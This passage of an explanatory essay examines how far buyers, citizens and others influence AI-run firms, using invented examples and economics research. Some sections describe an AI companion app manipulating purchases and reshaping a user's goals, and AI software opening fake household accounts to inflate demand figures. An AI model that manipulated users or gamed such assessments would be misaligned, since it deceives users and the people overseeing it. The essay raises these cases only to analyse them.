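10 × 0.05² + 90 × 0.00556² = 0.0250 + 0.0028 = 0.0278

and 1/0.0278 is 36. Spending is as concentrated as if 36 of the 100 people did all of it in equal amounts. The same calculation gives very different results for the rival American estimates.

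| Estimate | Top tenth's share of spending | Weight of each of them against each other person | Effective buyers per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 50% | 9.0 | 36 |
| Moody's, 2025 | 45.8% | 7.6 | 41 |
| Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues | 33% | 4.4 | 63 |
| Official survey, 2024 | 22.9% | 2.7 | 84 |

All these numbers are somewhat too high, because they treat everyone within each group as spending the same amount. They also measure how concentrated spending is, rather than how much control buyers have. If rich and poor people like the same bread, the grocer will stock it however unequal they are. Inequality matters when their tastes differ and the grocer has to choose. Suppose the grocer has one shelf left. Each of the ten rich people would spend $3 a week on good olive oil, and each of the other ninety would spend 30 cents on lentils. Olive oil would bring in $30 a week and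 lentils $27, so if the margins are equal, the grocer will stock the olive oil.

Full automation could make the weights much more unequal. Pringle cites Federal Reserve data showing that the top fifth by income hold almost 90% of shares and mutual funds. If wages disappeared and households lived on dividends alone, their spending might become proportional to their shareholdings. If the top fifth did 90% of the spending, each person in it would have 36 times the weight of each other person, and the effective number would fall to 25 in 100. The influence of buyers would then be hard to distinguish from the influence of owners. This is an extreme case, because the rich would save part of their dividends and a basic income would even things out further.

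### Hutt's reply about the poorer majority

According to Desmarais-Tremblay, William Hutt answered complaints about inequality in a review of *Equality*, by the socialist historian R. H. Tawney. Hutt argued that the community controls production and that it consists mainly of poor people. He added that producers often make the things poor people want at costs that fall as output rises. Because the poor were so numerous, he reasoned, the market would serve them, sometimes better than it served the rich.

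Hutt was right about the number of people, but buyers' influence in a market depends on how much they spend. Even in the official survey, the estimate most favourable to Hutt, the poorest three fifths of American households together spend only as much as the top fifth. On Moody's figures, those three fifths do 23% of the spending. The imbalance is greater worldwide. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues estimate that the poorer half of humanity did 12% of the world's consumer spending in 2025. On average, a person in the top tenth spent 18 times as much as a person in the poorer half, which implies that the top tenth did about 43% of the spending. That ratio has fallen from about 40 in 2000, a trend that favours Hutt.

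His point about costs is better. If the grocer needs a $50,000 oven to bake a new loaf, the oven costs $5 a head when 10,000 people want the loaf and $500 a head when 100 do. Many poor buyers can get a cheap loaf that a few rich ones could not. But this works only where producers can expand. The journalist Douglas Jay, who had reviewed Hutt's book unfavourably, raised cases where they cannot in a 1936 letter to The Spectator, *Economists and the Public*. He denied that everyone gains when a rich man's five shillings outbid a poor man's one, or when a surgeon turns away patients who cannot pay the going price. A surgeon's hours are limited, as are land near a city and electricity on a crowded grid.

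In his own letter to The Spectator a week earlier, Hutt pointed out that his book had a chapter on ways to attain equality, and he held that each individual's preferences ought to have an equal influence on production. Fellner and Spash note that he wanted progressive income taxes, heavy inheritance taxes and public education to bring this about. Buyers cannot impose taxes through their purchases, so on Hutt's own account, consumer sovereignty is fair only after a government has redistributed the money consumers spend.

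### Small groups with unusual tastes

Falling costs help large groups at the expense of small ones, whether or not the small ones are poor. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, gives the example of someone who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota. Like the magazine in James Buchanan's example, a restaurant must cover its fixed costs, so she will find one only if enough of her neighbours want Afghan food too. Waldfogel offers this as an objection to economists such as Milton Friedman, who had praised markets because they spare minorities from having to conform.

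He tested the idea on 246 American radio markets. Black and white listeners preferred very different programmes. Cities with more black residents had more stations aimed at black listeners, but additional white residents did not increase the number of these stations and may have reduced it. George and Waldfogel (2000), in *Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?*, found a similar pattern among newspaper readers.

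Fewer products for a smaller group need not be unfair, since a government that cared equally about everyone would also spend less on a product that few people wanted. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, show how a market can create a larger gap between the groups than such a government would. In their example, a majority of 1,000 people and a minority of 500 each consume only products aimed at them. The first product attracts a quarter of a group, the second another eighth, the third another sixteenth, and so on. Each customer pays 1, each product costs 100 to provide, and products aimed at the same group split its customers equally.

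Four products for the majority attract about 469 customers, or 117 each, which is enough for all four to cover their costs. A fifth would lower the average to 97, which is too few. The minority gets one product, with 125 customers, because two would have only 94 each. But the majority's fourth product added just 31 people who were not already buying and took the rest of its customers from the other three, while a second minority product would have added 62 or 63 new people at the same cost. The market outcome is like that of a planner who gives more weight to a majority customer than to a minority one.

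Berry and colleagues estimated that the American radio market in 2005 in effect gave a white listener two to three times the weight of a black listener, and a non-Hispanic listener one and a half to two times the weight of a Hispanic listener. This disparity can arise even if no station manager is prejudiced, so replacing the managers with software would not remove it.

Waldfogel suggested that satellite and internet broadcasting might help small groups by enlarging the market beyond a single city. Automation might also help them by lowering fixed costs, but it would not give their members equal weight. If each product in the example cost 50 instead of 100, the minority would be much better served, with four products. The majority would get nine, though the ninth would attract only one new customer, while a fifth product for the minority would have attracted about eight.

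### People who never buy

An externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction brings to someone who is not party to it. Suppose a job on the data-centre supplier's machines is worth $10 to the customer and costs the supplier $8, while the fumes from its generators do $5 of harm to people living nearby. The customer and the supplier go ahead because they gain $2 between them, although everyone together is $3 worse off. The neighbours are not customers, so they cannot put pressure on the supplier by cancelling an order.

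A dispute on the border between Tennessee and Mississippi is an example. Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre in Memphis and powered it partly with gas turbines just over the state line in Southaven. In February 2026 the civil-rights organisation NAACP gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act, alleging that the company was running more than two dozen turbines without the required air permits. Mississippi's regulator had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit for their first year. Whoever is right about the law, people who live near the turbines breathe the exhaust whether or not they use xAI's chatbot. Subscribers among them could cancel, but that would be a weak way to object, and it isn't an option for the others.

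Displaced workers are harmed through prices and wages, as when the unstaffed grocer undercuts a staffed shop and a baker there loses her job. Economists usually treat such losses separately from pollution because shoppers gain from the lower prices. That gain matters to whether the change is efficient, but not to whether the baker has influence over the grocer. She has none as a worker, and she now has less money to influence it as a buyer.

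A firm can also collect data about people who have never dealt with it. Lena tells the companion app's character about her sister's illness. If the firm that runs the app sells insurers a model trained on its conversations, the sister may pay more for cover, and she can't respond by closing her account because she has never had one.

Children spend little of their own money, and what firms sell for them depends mostly on what their parents want. People not yet born spend nothing. A defender of consumer sovereignty can reply that markets represent future buyers, because an owner who ruins farmland today loses what later buyers would have paid for it. This is a good argument for things that someone can own and sell, but it doesn't cover the climate, which nobody owns. Even the price of farmland barely reflects distant losses. At an interest rate of 5%, $1,000 of damage a century from now lowers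 today's price by less than $8.

### When the users are trapped too

Customers themselves can suffer from what other customers buy. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, most of whom used TikTok or Instagram.

The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the platform. They then asked whether each student would want to be paid, or would be willing to pay, if the other students at their university deactivated too. The choices involved real payments, so students had a reason to answer truthfully.

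| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| What non-users would pay for others to leave | $67 | $39 |

On average, TikTok users would have paid $28 to be rid of it together, even though the first row alone suggests that it was worth $59 a month to them. Both answers make sense if being off TikTok is unpleasant mainly because everyone else is on it. A user is $59 worse off if she leaves alone and $28 better off if all users leave together, so other people's use costs an abstainer $59 + $28 = $87. The sum for Instagram is $57. People without accounts, who already abstain, gave lower but still substantial figures.

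The respondents were students imagining a month in which their own university went without, so the sums may not apply to older people or to a permanent shutdown. Some may also have overstated how glad they would be to leave. But the difference between the first two rows is large, and it undermines the inference that heavy users of a product approve of it. Suppose everyone at a school uses the companion app and talks about what its character said. A pupil who dislikes the app may join to avoid being left out, and her use then makes it harder for the next pupil to stay off it. Advertisers, who are the app's paying customers, see only that use is growing. A boycott could relieve this pressure only if most pupils joined it at once.

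### Who ought to have a say

One way to decide whom to count is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). The principle explains why excluding the neighbours seems wrong. It also shows how far counting buyers falls short of counting humanity, since a firm can affect people who don't buy from it.

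The difficulty is that nearly everyone is affected by something a large firm does. The data-centre supplier raises the price of processors for a hospital in another country, and its emissions reach people everywhere. Goodin found a deeper problem, which is that who is affected depends on what the deciders choose, and their choice depends on who they are. If a council votes to keep a power station out, the people who would have lived beside it are unaffected only because of how the vote went. He concluded that the principle must cover everyone any possible decision might affect, which would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. He thought this pointed towards something like world government or, failing that, compensating outsiders for harm.

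Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed a more workable rule in 2010: people's power over a decision should be in proportion to their stake in it. A family beside the turbines would have a large say, and a distant hospital a small one. But somebody still has to measure the stakes, and people have reason to exaggerate theirs. Spending cannot be used to measure them, because it reflects how much money people have as well as how much they care.

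The all-affected principle concerns who should influence a firm, but counting the firm's power as human influence requires finding out who actually does. A firm that answers to a tenth of the people it affects is still under some human influence. An assessor who reports this should say which people have that influence, and list those who have a large stake in what the firm does but no means of making it change.

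### Taxes, lawsuits, bargaining and votes

Defenders of markets have well-developed answers to externalities, and each would work in the example of the $10 computing job. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed a century ago a tax equal to the harm. Here it would raise the supplier's cost from $8 to $13, and the customer would no longer order the job. Liability would have the same effect if courts made the supplier pay the neighbours $5 for each job.

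Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain at no cost, they will reach the efficient result whoever holds the legal right. Suppose a job earns a supplier $2 but its pollution costs 5,000 neighbours a total of $5. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the supplier will not run the job, because it would have to pay them at least $5. If the supplier has a right to pollute, the neighbours can pay it $3 to stop, which leaves both sides better off than if the job went ahead. In practice, so many neighbours would have trouble agreeing on who pays, and Coase stressed that such costs often prevent a deal. Who holds the right also affects how much money each side has afterwards, since the neighbours pay the $3 only if the supplier has the right to pollute.

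Voters can also elect a government that limits pollution, pays displaced workers or restricts the sale of data. A defender of consumer sovereignty can say that these measures complete it. Once a tax adds the neighbours' loss to the price, shoppers take that loss into account whenever they buy, even if they have never heard of the neighbours.

That is true of the shoppers' behaviour, but it credits the influence to the wrong people. The customer who cancels her order after the tax is responding to a higher price, and the price rose because a legislature taxed the harm to the neighbours' lungs. If the tax were zero, the same customer with the same wants would have bought. The tax, the lawsuit and the pollution limit would restrain the supplier just as well if it sold only to unstaffed firms, with no human buyer at the end of any chain of orders, so the influence cannot have come from customers.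 It belongs to citizens, the courts that enforce their rights, and neighbours bargaining with rights that the law gave them.

Herrine, in *Consumer Protection after Consumer Sovereignty*, makes a similar point about laws that protect shoppers themselves. He rejects the idea that people collectively control what an economy provides through their individual purchases. He sees consumer law as part of society's control over business, and as political because somebody has to decide whose interests a market should serve. He cites consumers in eighteenth-century England who rioted, instead of relying on their purchases, to enforce what they considered a just price for grain.

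Hutt could accept much of this. He called electors' sovereignty and consumers' sovereignty complementary, and together they may give people a good deal of influence over an unstaffed firm. But votes can make up for unequal money only if they are distributed more equally than money. Decades later, when considering how South Africa might move towards majority rule, Hutt proposed weighting votes by income or taxes paid to counter the effect of giving black citizens the vote. Under that scheme, the poorest buyers would also have had the least voting power.

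Political remedies also have gaps. Mississippi's regulator decides on the turbines in Southaven, but residents of Memphis cannot vote in Mississippi. Children and people not yet born cannot vote anywhere. A firm can also spend its profits lobbying against the tax that would restrain it, and a firm with no staff would not need to pay anyone to write its lobbying letters.

### Citizens and consumers

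It matters whether taxes and laws are credited to people as voters or as shoppers, because people often judge differently in the two roles. Buchanan's drinker, for example, votes for prohibition and visits his bootlegger. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff describes asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many said they would enjoy skiing there, and few intended to visit the valley as a wilderness, yet almost all of them opposed the resort.

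A market survey would have recorded these students as customers. Sagoff argued that their opposition was a judgement about what the country should do with the valley, not a weaker preference that the desire to ski could outweigh, and that it should be debated with reasons instead of priced. On this view, even perfect information about what people buy leaves out part of what they want from a firm.

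The difference also appears in real votes. Almost two thirds of California's voters approved Proposition 2, the 2008 measure on the confinement of farm animals, when most shoppers still bought eggs from caged hens. Some of these voters may have been glad to pay more for eggs as long as everyone else had to as well, which they could bring about by voting but not by shopping.

Economists have a less flattering explanation. Because one vote almost never decides the result, a voter can enjoy supporting a good cause at almost no cost, while a shopper pays extra for every box of eggs. If so, the purchase is a more reliable sign of what people are willing to give up. Voters and shoppers are also partly different people, since the biggest buyers of eggs may not have voted.

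An assessor needs to know whether the firm is responding to people as consumers or as citizens, but she doesn't have to decide which role shows their true wishes. If the unstaffed grocer changed its eggs because shoppers switched brands, she credits consumers in proportion to what they spend. If it changed them because the law required it, she credits citizens, including those who voted for the law and kept buying the cheapest eggs they could find.

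## Combining the steps: a worked assessment of three firms

Once an assessor has traced a firm's sales, measured how far its output follows them and estimated how many of the purchases are the buyers' own, she can multiply the results:

buyers' influence over what the firm makes = h × r × a

The figures for the three invented firms are all illustrative.

| | h | r | a | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
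| Grocer | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Companion app | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Data-centre supplier | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

The grocer's 0.63 means that about 63 of every 100 units it makes would have been different if households had wanted something else. Household purchases account for 92 of the 100 units, and households would have bought 85% of those, or about 78, without any steering. If they had wanted something else instead of those 78, the grocer would have changed 80% of them, or about 63. The AI system does not necessarily control the other 37, since owners, regulators or investors may steer some of them. This reading also assumes that r, which economists estimate from small changes in demand, holds for a large one.

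Most of the inputs are weak. The grocer's *h* is the figure for the goods sector in the two-sector economy, although a grocer that sold only to households would have an *h* of 1. The supplier's *h* is the figure for the computing sector, and the grocer's *r* comes from the bread example. Only the app's *a* comes from real people's choices, in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books. It applies only if the app's character promotes products as hard as their openly persuasive chatbot did.

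The other five inputs are assumptions. The grocer's *a* is below the 0.93 of a typical brand advertised on television because its app also ranks what shoppers see. The companion app's *h* allows for advertisers that sell to businesses. Its *r* is low because a change in what shoppers buy affects the app only through what advertisers will pay. The supplier's *r* allows for the years it takes to build a data centre. Its *a* of 0.95 assumes that the firms between it and households also do little steering. If a third of its household demand came through the companion app, its *a* would fall to about 0.76 and its product to 0.14.

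### What the product leaves out

The product covers only what a firm makes and how much of it. An assessor should report three other things beside it.

| | Discretion | Unequal buyers | Affected non-customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocer | Leases farmland and leaves it idle; lobbies on planning rules | Spending as concentrated as if 36 to 84 of every 100 people did all of it equally | The baker who lost her job at a rival shop |
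| Companion app | Could sell insurers a model trained on its users' conversations | A lonely user who buys nothing advertised counts for nothing | Lena's sister, whose illness Lena described to the app |
| Data-centre supplier | Chooses whether to design new processors for weapons or for medicine | Unknown until someone identifies the households behind its orders | People who breathe the fumes from its generators |

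These can't be reliably turned into further factors, because nobody has a common unit for bread and farmland. If the idle farmland were half of the grocer's power over the town, and shoppers had no control over it, the grocer's 0.63 would fall to 0.31. That "half" would be invented, yet it would affect the result more than any of the measurements.

### One number or a profile

Instead of a single score, an assessor can give a profile, which lists the component scores separately. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives arguments for both. A single number is easier to interpret, lets people follow progress over time and attracts attention from the press and policymakers. It can also hide a serious failing in one component, and opponents of such indices object that the weights are arbitrary. The product h × r × a also involves a choice about weighting, even though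 no weights are visible, because it treats the three inputs alike.

The method of combining scores can change the result as much as the scores do. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 methods on ten invented countries, scored on emissions, use of materials, life expectancy, education and income. One country has zeros for both environmental measures. By simple average it scores 0.47 and beats a country with no zeros, which scores 0.44. When each country's overall score is its lowest score on any measure, it ties for last place. The choice of method also changes the results for the three firms.

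| Way of combining h, r and a | Grocer | Companion app | Data-centre supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Weakest score | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The app ranks last under two of these methods and the supplier under the third. The average is the worst of the three for this purpose, because it lets a high score make up for a low one. A firm that sold nothing to households, directly or indirectly, could still average 0.67 by scoring 1 on *r* and *a*, although no household would have any influence over it.

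A profile is a better way to report a firm than a single score. The app and the supplier both have low products, but for different reasons. The supplier's main weakness is that few of its orders lead back to households, which changing its sales methods would not fix. The app could raise its *a* immediately by telling its character to stop promoting things. A single score might also lead readers to credit the grocer's shoppers with 63% of everything the grocer does, including the farmland. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well AI assistants support human agency and scores six behaviours separately. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values, a weakness that a total alone would hide.

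Defenders of the single score can answer that a profile is easy to abuse. The supplier's owners could advertise its 0.95 and leave out its 0.31. The assessor should therefore print the product as one line of the profile, labelled as covering only what the firm makes. If a regulator needs a yes or no, it can set a minimum for each score, much as da Silva Vieira and colleagues, in one of their methods, excluded any country that scored below 0.2 on an environmental measure. With a minimum of 0.4, the app would fail on *a* and the supplier would fail on *h*, and the reason for each failure would be clear to everyone.

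Another compromise is to calculate a total and then reduce it for bad conduct. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores countries, multiplies a government's total by 0.96 for one documented count of misusing AI, and by 0.9 for four or more. The penalty is visible but small. Four counts would lower the grocer's score from 0.63 to 0.56, still well ahead of the other two firms, and readers could not tell from the number that the offence involved farmland.

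According to da Silva Vieira and colleagues, the experts who advise the United Nations on measures of progress beyond GDP also proposed a dashboard of separate indicators in 2026, rather than a single index, and left headline figures to a future scientific committee.

### Published scales of human influence

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a score for humanity's effective agency that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). They say that the scale is uncalibrated and indicates only a direction, and that it does not specify how influence is distributed among people. They describe human survival and civilisation's capacities separately, and these need not use the same scale.

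Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, score the independence of AI agents instead. They give each agent four numbers: how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's, how often it acts outside what the supervisor would approve, how far its goals differ from the supervisor's, and how much of its communication with other agents it starts itself. They publish these four numbers alongside a weighted total.

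Heitzig and Potham come closest to including unequal buyers in the number itself. They score a person's ability to attain each possible goal from 0 to 1, and combine the resulting bits of power across people like this:

total power = −log₂(2^(−ξ × power of person 1) + 2^(−ξ × power of person 2) + …)

The parameter ξ sets how much inequality counts against the total. Suppose ξ is 1 and two shoppers have three bits each. The total is −log₂(1/8 + 1/8), or 2. If one shopper has six bits and the other has none, the total falls to about −0.02, although they still have six bits between them. The product h × r × a is the same in both cases. Heitzig and Potham concede that their measure will almost certainly miss subtle aspects of power, and they have not yet developed a way to estimate the measure in large, realistic settings.

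A scale doesn't have to be numerical. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts 250,000 conversations into five levels, from tasks that the AI handles alone to tasks that need continuous human involvement. An assessor could sort orders from shopping agents similarly. Maria's request for a named brand of milk would be near the human end, and her request for a week's dinners under $100 would be closer to the AI end. Using levels avoids false precision, but they can't be multiplied by h.

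None of these scales measures how far customers steer a firm, so they cannot be used to check the grocer's 0.63.

### How the order changes

The app's *a* depends on how it sells. Salvi and colleagues' other chatbots give values from 0.40 to 0.84, with the highest for the chatbot that lists sponsored books first but describes them neutrally. The supplier's *h* depends on how much of its customers' investment will eventually serve households. The grocer's *r* ranges from the estimate for milk, at the low end, to the long-run figure from the bread example.

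| Input that changes | Range | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app's *a* | 0.37 to 0.84 | 0.09 to 0.20 |
| Data-centre supplier's h | 0.31 to 1.00 | 0.18 to 0.57 |
| Grocer's r | 0.56 to 0.98 | 0.44 to 0.77 |

With the supplier at 0.18, the app overtakes it once the app's *a* passes 0.74. The order of these two firms therefore depends on an instruction that the app's operator could quickly rewrite. The grocer would also lose its lead to the supplier, by 0.44 to 0.57, if all of the supplier's new capacity ended up serving households and the grocer responded to demand as weakly as milk producers do.

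The grocer stays ahead of the app throughout these ranges, but the app's h and r are guesses. If both were 0.80 and its *a* were 0.84, the app's product would be 0.54. An assessor who published only the original products would be claiming a ranking that her evidence cannot support. Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) propose giving each unit in an index an interval instead of one value. Their intervals reflect how far a high score may make up for a low one, but intervals also suit uncertain inputs.

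### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

A lack of competition can lower *r* and *a* together, because a grocer with no rivals nearby can ignore what customers ask for and talk them into something else. Suppose 100 customers come in for rye bread, but the grocer stocks only 80 loaves and its app persuades the other 20 customers to take wheat. An assessor could record an *r* of 0.80, because the grocer met 80 of the 100 requests, and an *a* of 0.80, because it steered 20 of the 100 purchases. The product is 0.64, even though 80 customers got the bread they came for, because the assessor has counted the same 20 customers twice.

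Averages can mislead even when she counts every loss once. Suppose half of the grocer's sales are staples that every shop sells, with r and *a* both at 1.00. The other half are snacks that nobody else in town sells, with an r of 0.60 and an *a* of 0.70. The averages are the 0.80 and 0.85 in the grocer's assessment, and their product is 0.68. Working out each half separately gives

(1.00 × 1.00 + 0.60 × 0.70) / 2 = 0.71

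Multiplying the averages understates buyers' influence here because both scores are low for the same goods. If the staples had an r of 0.60 and the snacks an r of 1.00, the correct figure would be 0.65, and multiplying the averages would overstate it.

Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two of their autonomy scores on the ground that they describe structurally independent things. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying their own probabilities of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment, because they have not assumed that these are independent. Scores can be multiplied without assuming independence if each is measured only within the portion left by the previous one. The assessor first finds the share of the firm's output that serves households, then the share of that output that households would have bought unprompted, and then how far the firm follows changes in those purchases.

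This could make a large difference to the supplier. Its r of 0.60 covers all its orders. If it serves large investors first and makes everyone else wait, its r for orders that lead back to households might be only 0.30, and its product would fall from 0.18 to 0.09.

### When several groups get credit for one decision

Buyers, owners and regulators may all have a claim to the same decision. A useful test is whether a different choice by a group would have changed the decision, and more than one group often passes. The grocer bakes rye because shoppers buy it, but the owners could have told its system to bake only wheat, and a food inspector could have closed the bakery. All three should be credited, but adding their credits together would wrongly give people 300% of the influence.

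The rule fails when each of two groups would have caused the same change on its own. Suppose shoppers stop buying eggs from caged hens, and in the same month a law bans their sale. The assessor runs a copy of the grocer's ordering software without the law, then without the change in shopping, then without either. The software keeps ordering the eggs only in the last run. A different choice by just one group, shoppers or legislators, would not have kept the eggs on sale, so neither group gets credit under the rule, although people clearly brought about the change.

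Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a repair. They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause, and call that number N:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five votes have to change before any single one matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If he wins by 6 to 5, each of his voters has a degree of 1. In the egg case, the law and the shoppers' choice each matter only once the assessor removes the other, so each group has a degree of 1/2.

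Timing can change this. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. She gets 1/2, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown hers, and Billy gets 0. If the grocer dropped the eggs in March because sales had fallen, and the law took effect in June, the shoppers get 1/2 and the law gets 0, unless the software was already adjusting for the ban.

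These degrees are not shares of a whole. Six winning voters with a degree of 1 each add up to 6, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the degree does not behave at all like a probability. It also measures unequal weight poorly. In one of the paper's examples, a voter with a bloc of 8 votes has a degree of 1 and a voter with 3 votes has 1/2. If blocs can be split, the smaller voter would still have a degree of 1/2 with only one vote to the larger voter's 1,000.

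The answer also depends on how the assessor draws the groups. If she divides the egg buyers into rich and poor, and either half could have changed the grocer's mind on its own, there are three sufficient groups with 1/3 each. The buyers' combined share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, though nothing in the shop has changed. *What caused what?* (2017) objects to a related method that treats every group of six among 11 unanimous voters as a cause, because each voter would then belong to 252 causes. The assessor should choose her groups before she looks at the decision.

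Some theories of accountability require the credit to add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga make this one of four conditions; another is that nobody's responsibility for an outcome can exceed their ability to foresee it. They prove that, in their model, no allocation can meet all four conditions when people and sufficiently independent AI agents respond to each other in a loop. Suppose a user and the companion app form such a loop, and the app scores 0.80 both for acting outside human approval and for independence of belief. The product is 0.64, so on their formula each party can bear at most 0.36 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.72, which leaves at least 0.28 unassigned.

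That gap is serious for a court that has to decide who pays, but less so for someone measuring human influence, because she has no reason to expect that people influence everything a firm does. She should never raise the buyers' score just to make the credits add up to 1.

### Signs of a faulty assessment

An assessor may mistake customers' satisfaction for control over the firm. The sign of this mistake is that she relies on ratings and surveys, and nobody has checked what the firm would do if its customers wanted something different. In Salvi and colleagues' study, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than people who searched, even when the chatbot was steering them, so a satisfaction survey would have ranked the most manipulative chatbot above the search page.

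Revenue is a poor sign of consent when customers have no good alternative, as with the shopper who disliked the idle farmland but stayed a customer. An assessor should suspect that she has confused revenue with consent if a firm's score rises after its last nearby rival closes, or if customers who keep buying say they would pay for everyone to stop, as many students said about TikTok.

Purchases by AI systems can be recorded as household demand. A firm's software may open thousands of accounts that look like families' accounts, or an agent may spend money that no person owns. The firm's h then rises, but the spending in households' own bank records does not. Identical baskets ordered at the same second are another sign. A popular shopping agent that serves real families could also produce them, so the assessor has to trace the money to its owner. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the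 scale of unsupervised AI spending as one measure of human control over the economy. National figures on such spending would show the assessor how large this error could be.

The hardest fault to detect is a firm that raises its score by changing the people the assessor surveys. If the companion app persuades Lena that she never cared much for her friends, she will truthfully report that it gives her what she wants. The sign is a difference between long-standing users and new ones, whose wishes the app has had less time to shape. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) suggests a baseline for measuring the harm:

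disempowerment = what the person could have attained alone − what she can expect to attain with the adviser

It values both terms by the aims Lena had at the start. Suppose she could have reached 10 by those standards without the app, and reaches 6 with it. Her disempowerment is 4, even if she would now rate her life a 9. The paper leaves modeling changes in a person's goals to future work, but its fixed baseline stops such a change from raising the score. To use this measure on the app, an assessor would have to record what new users want before their first conversation.
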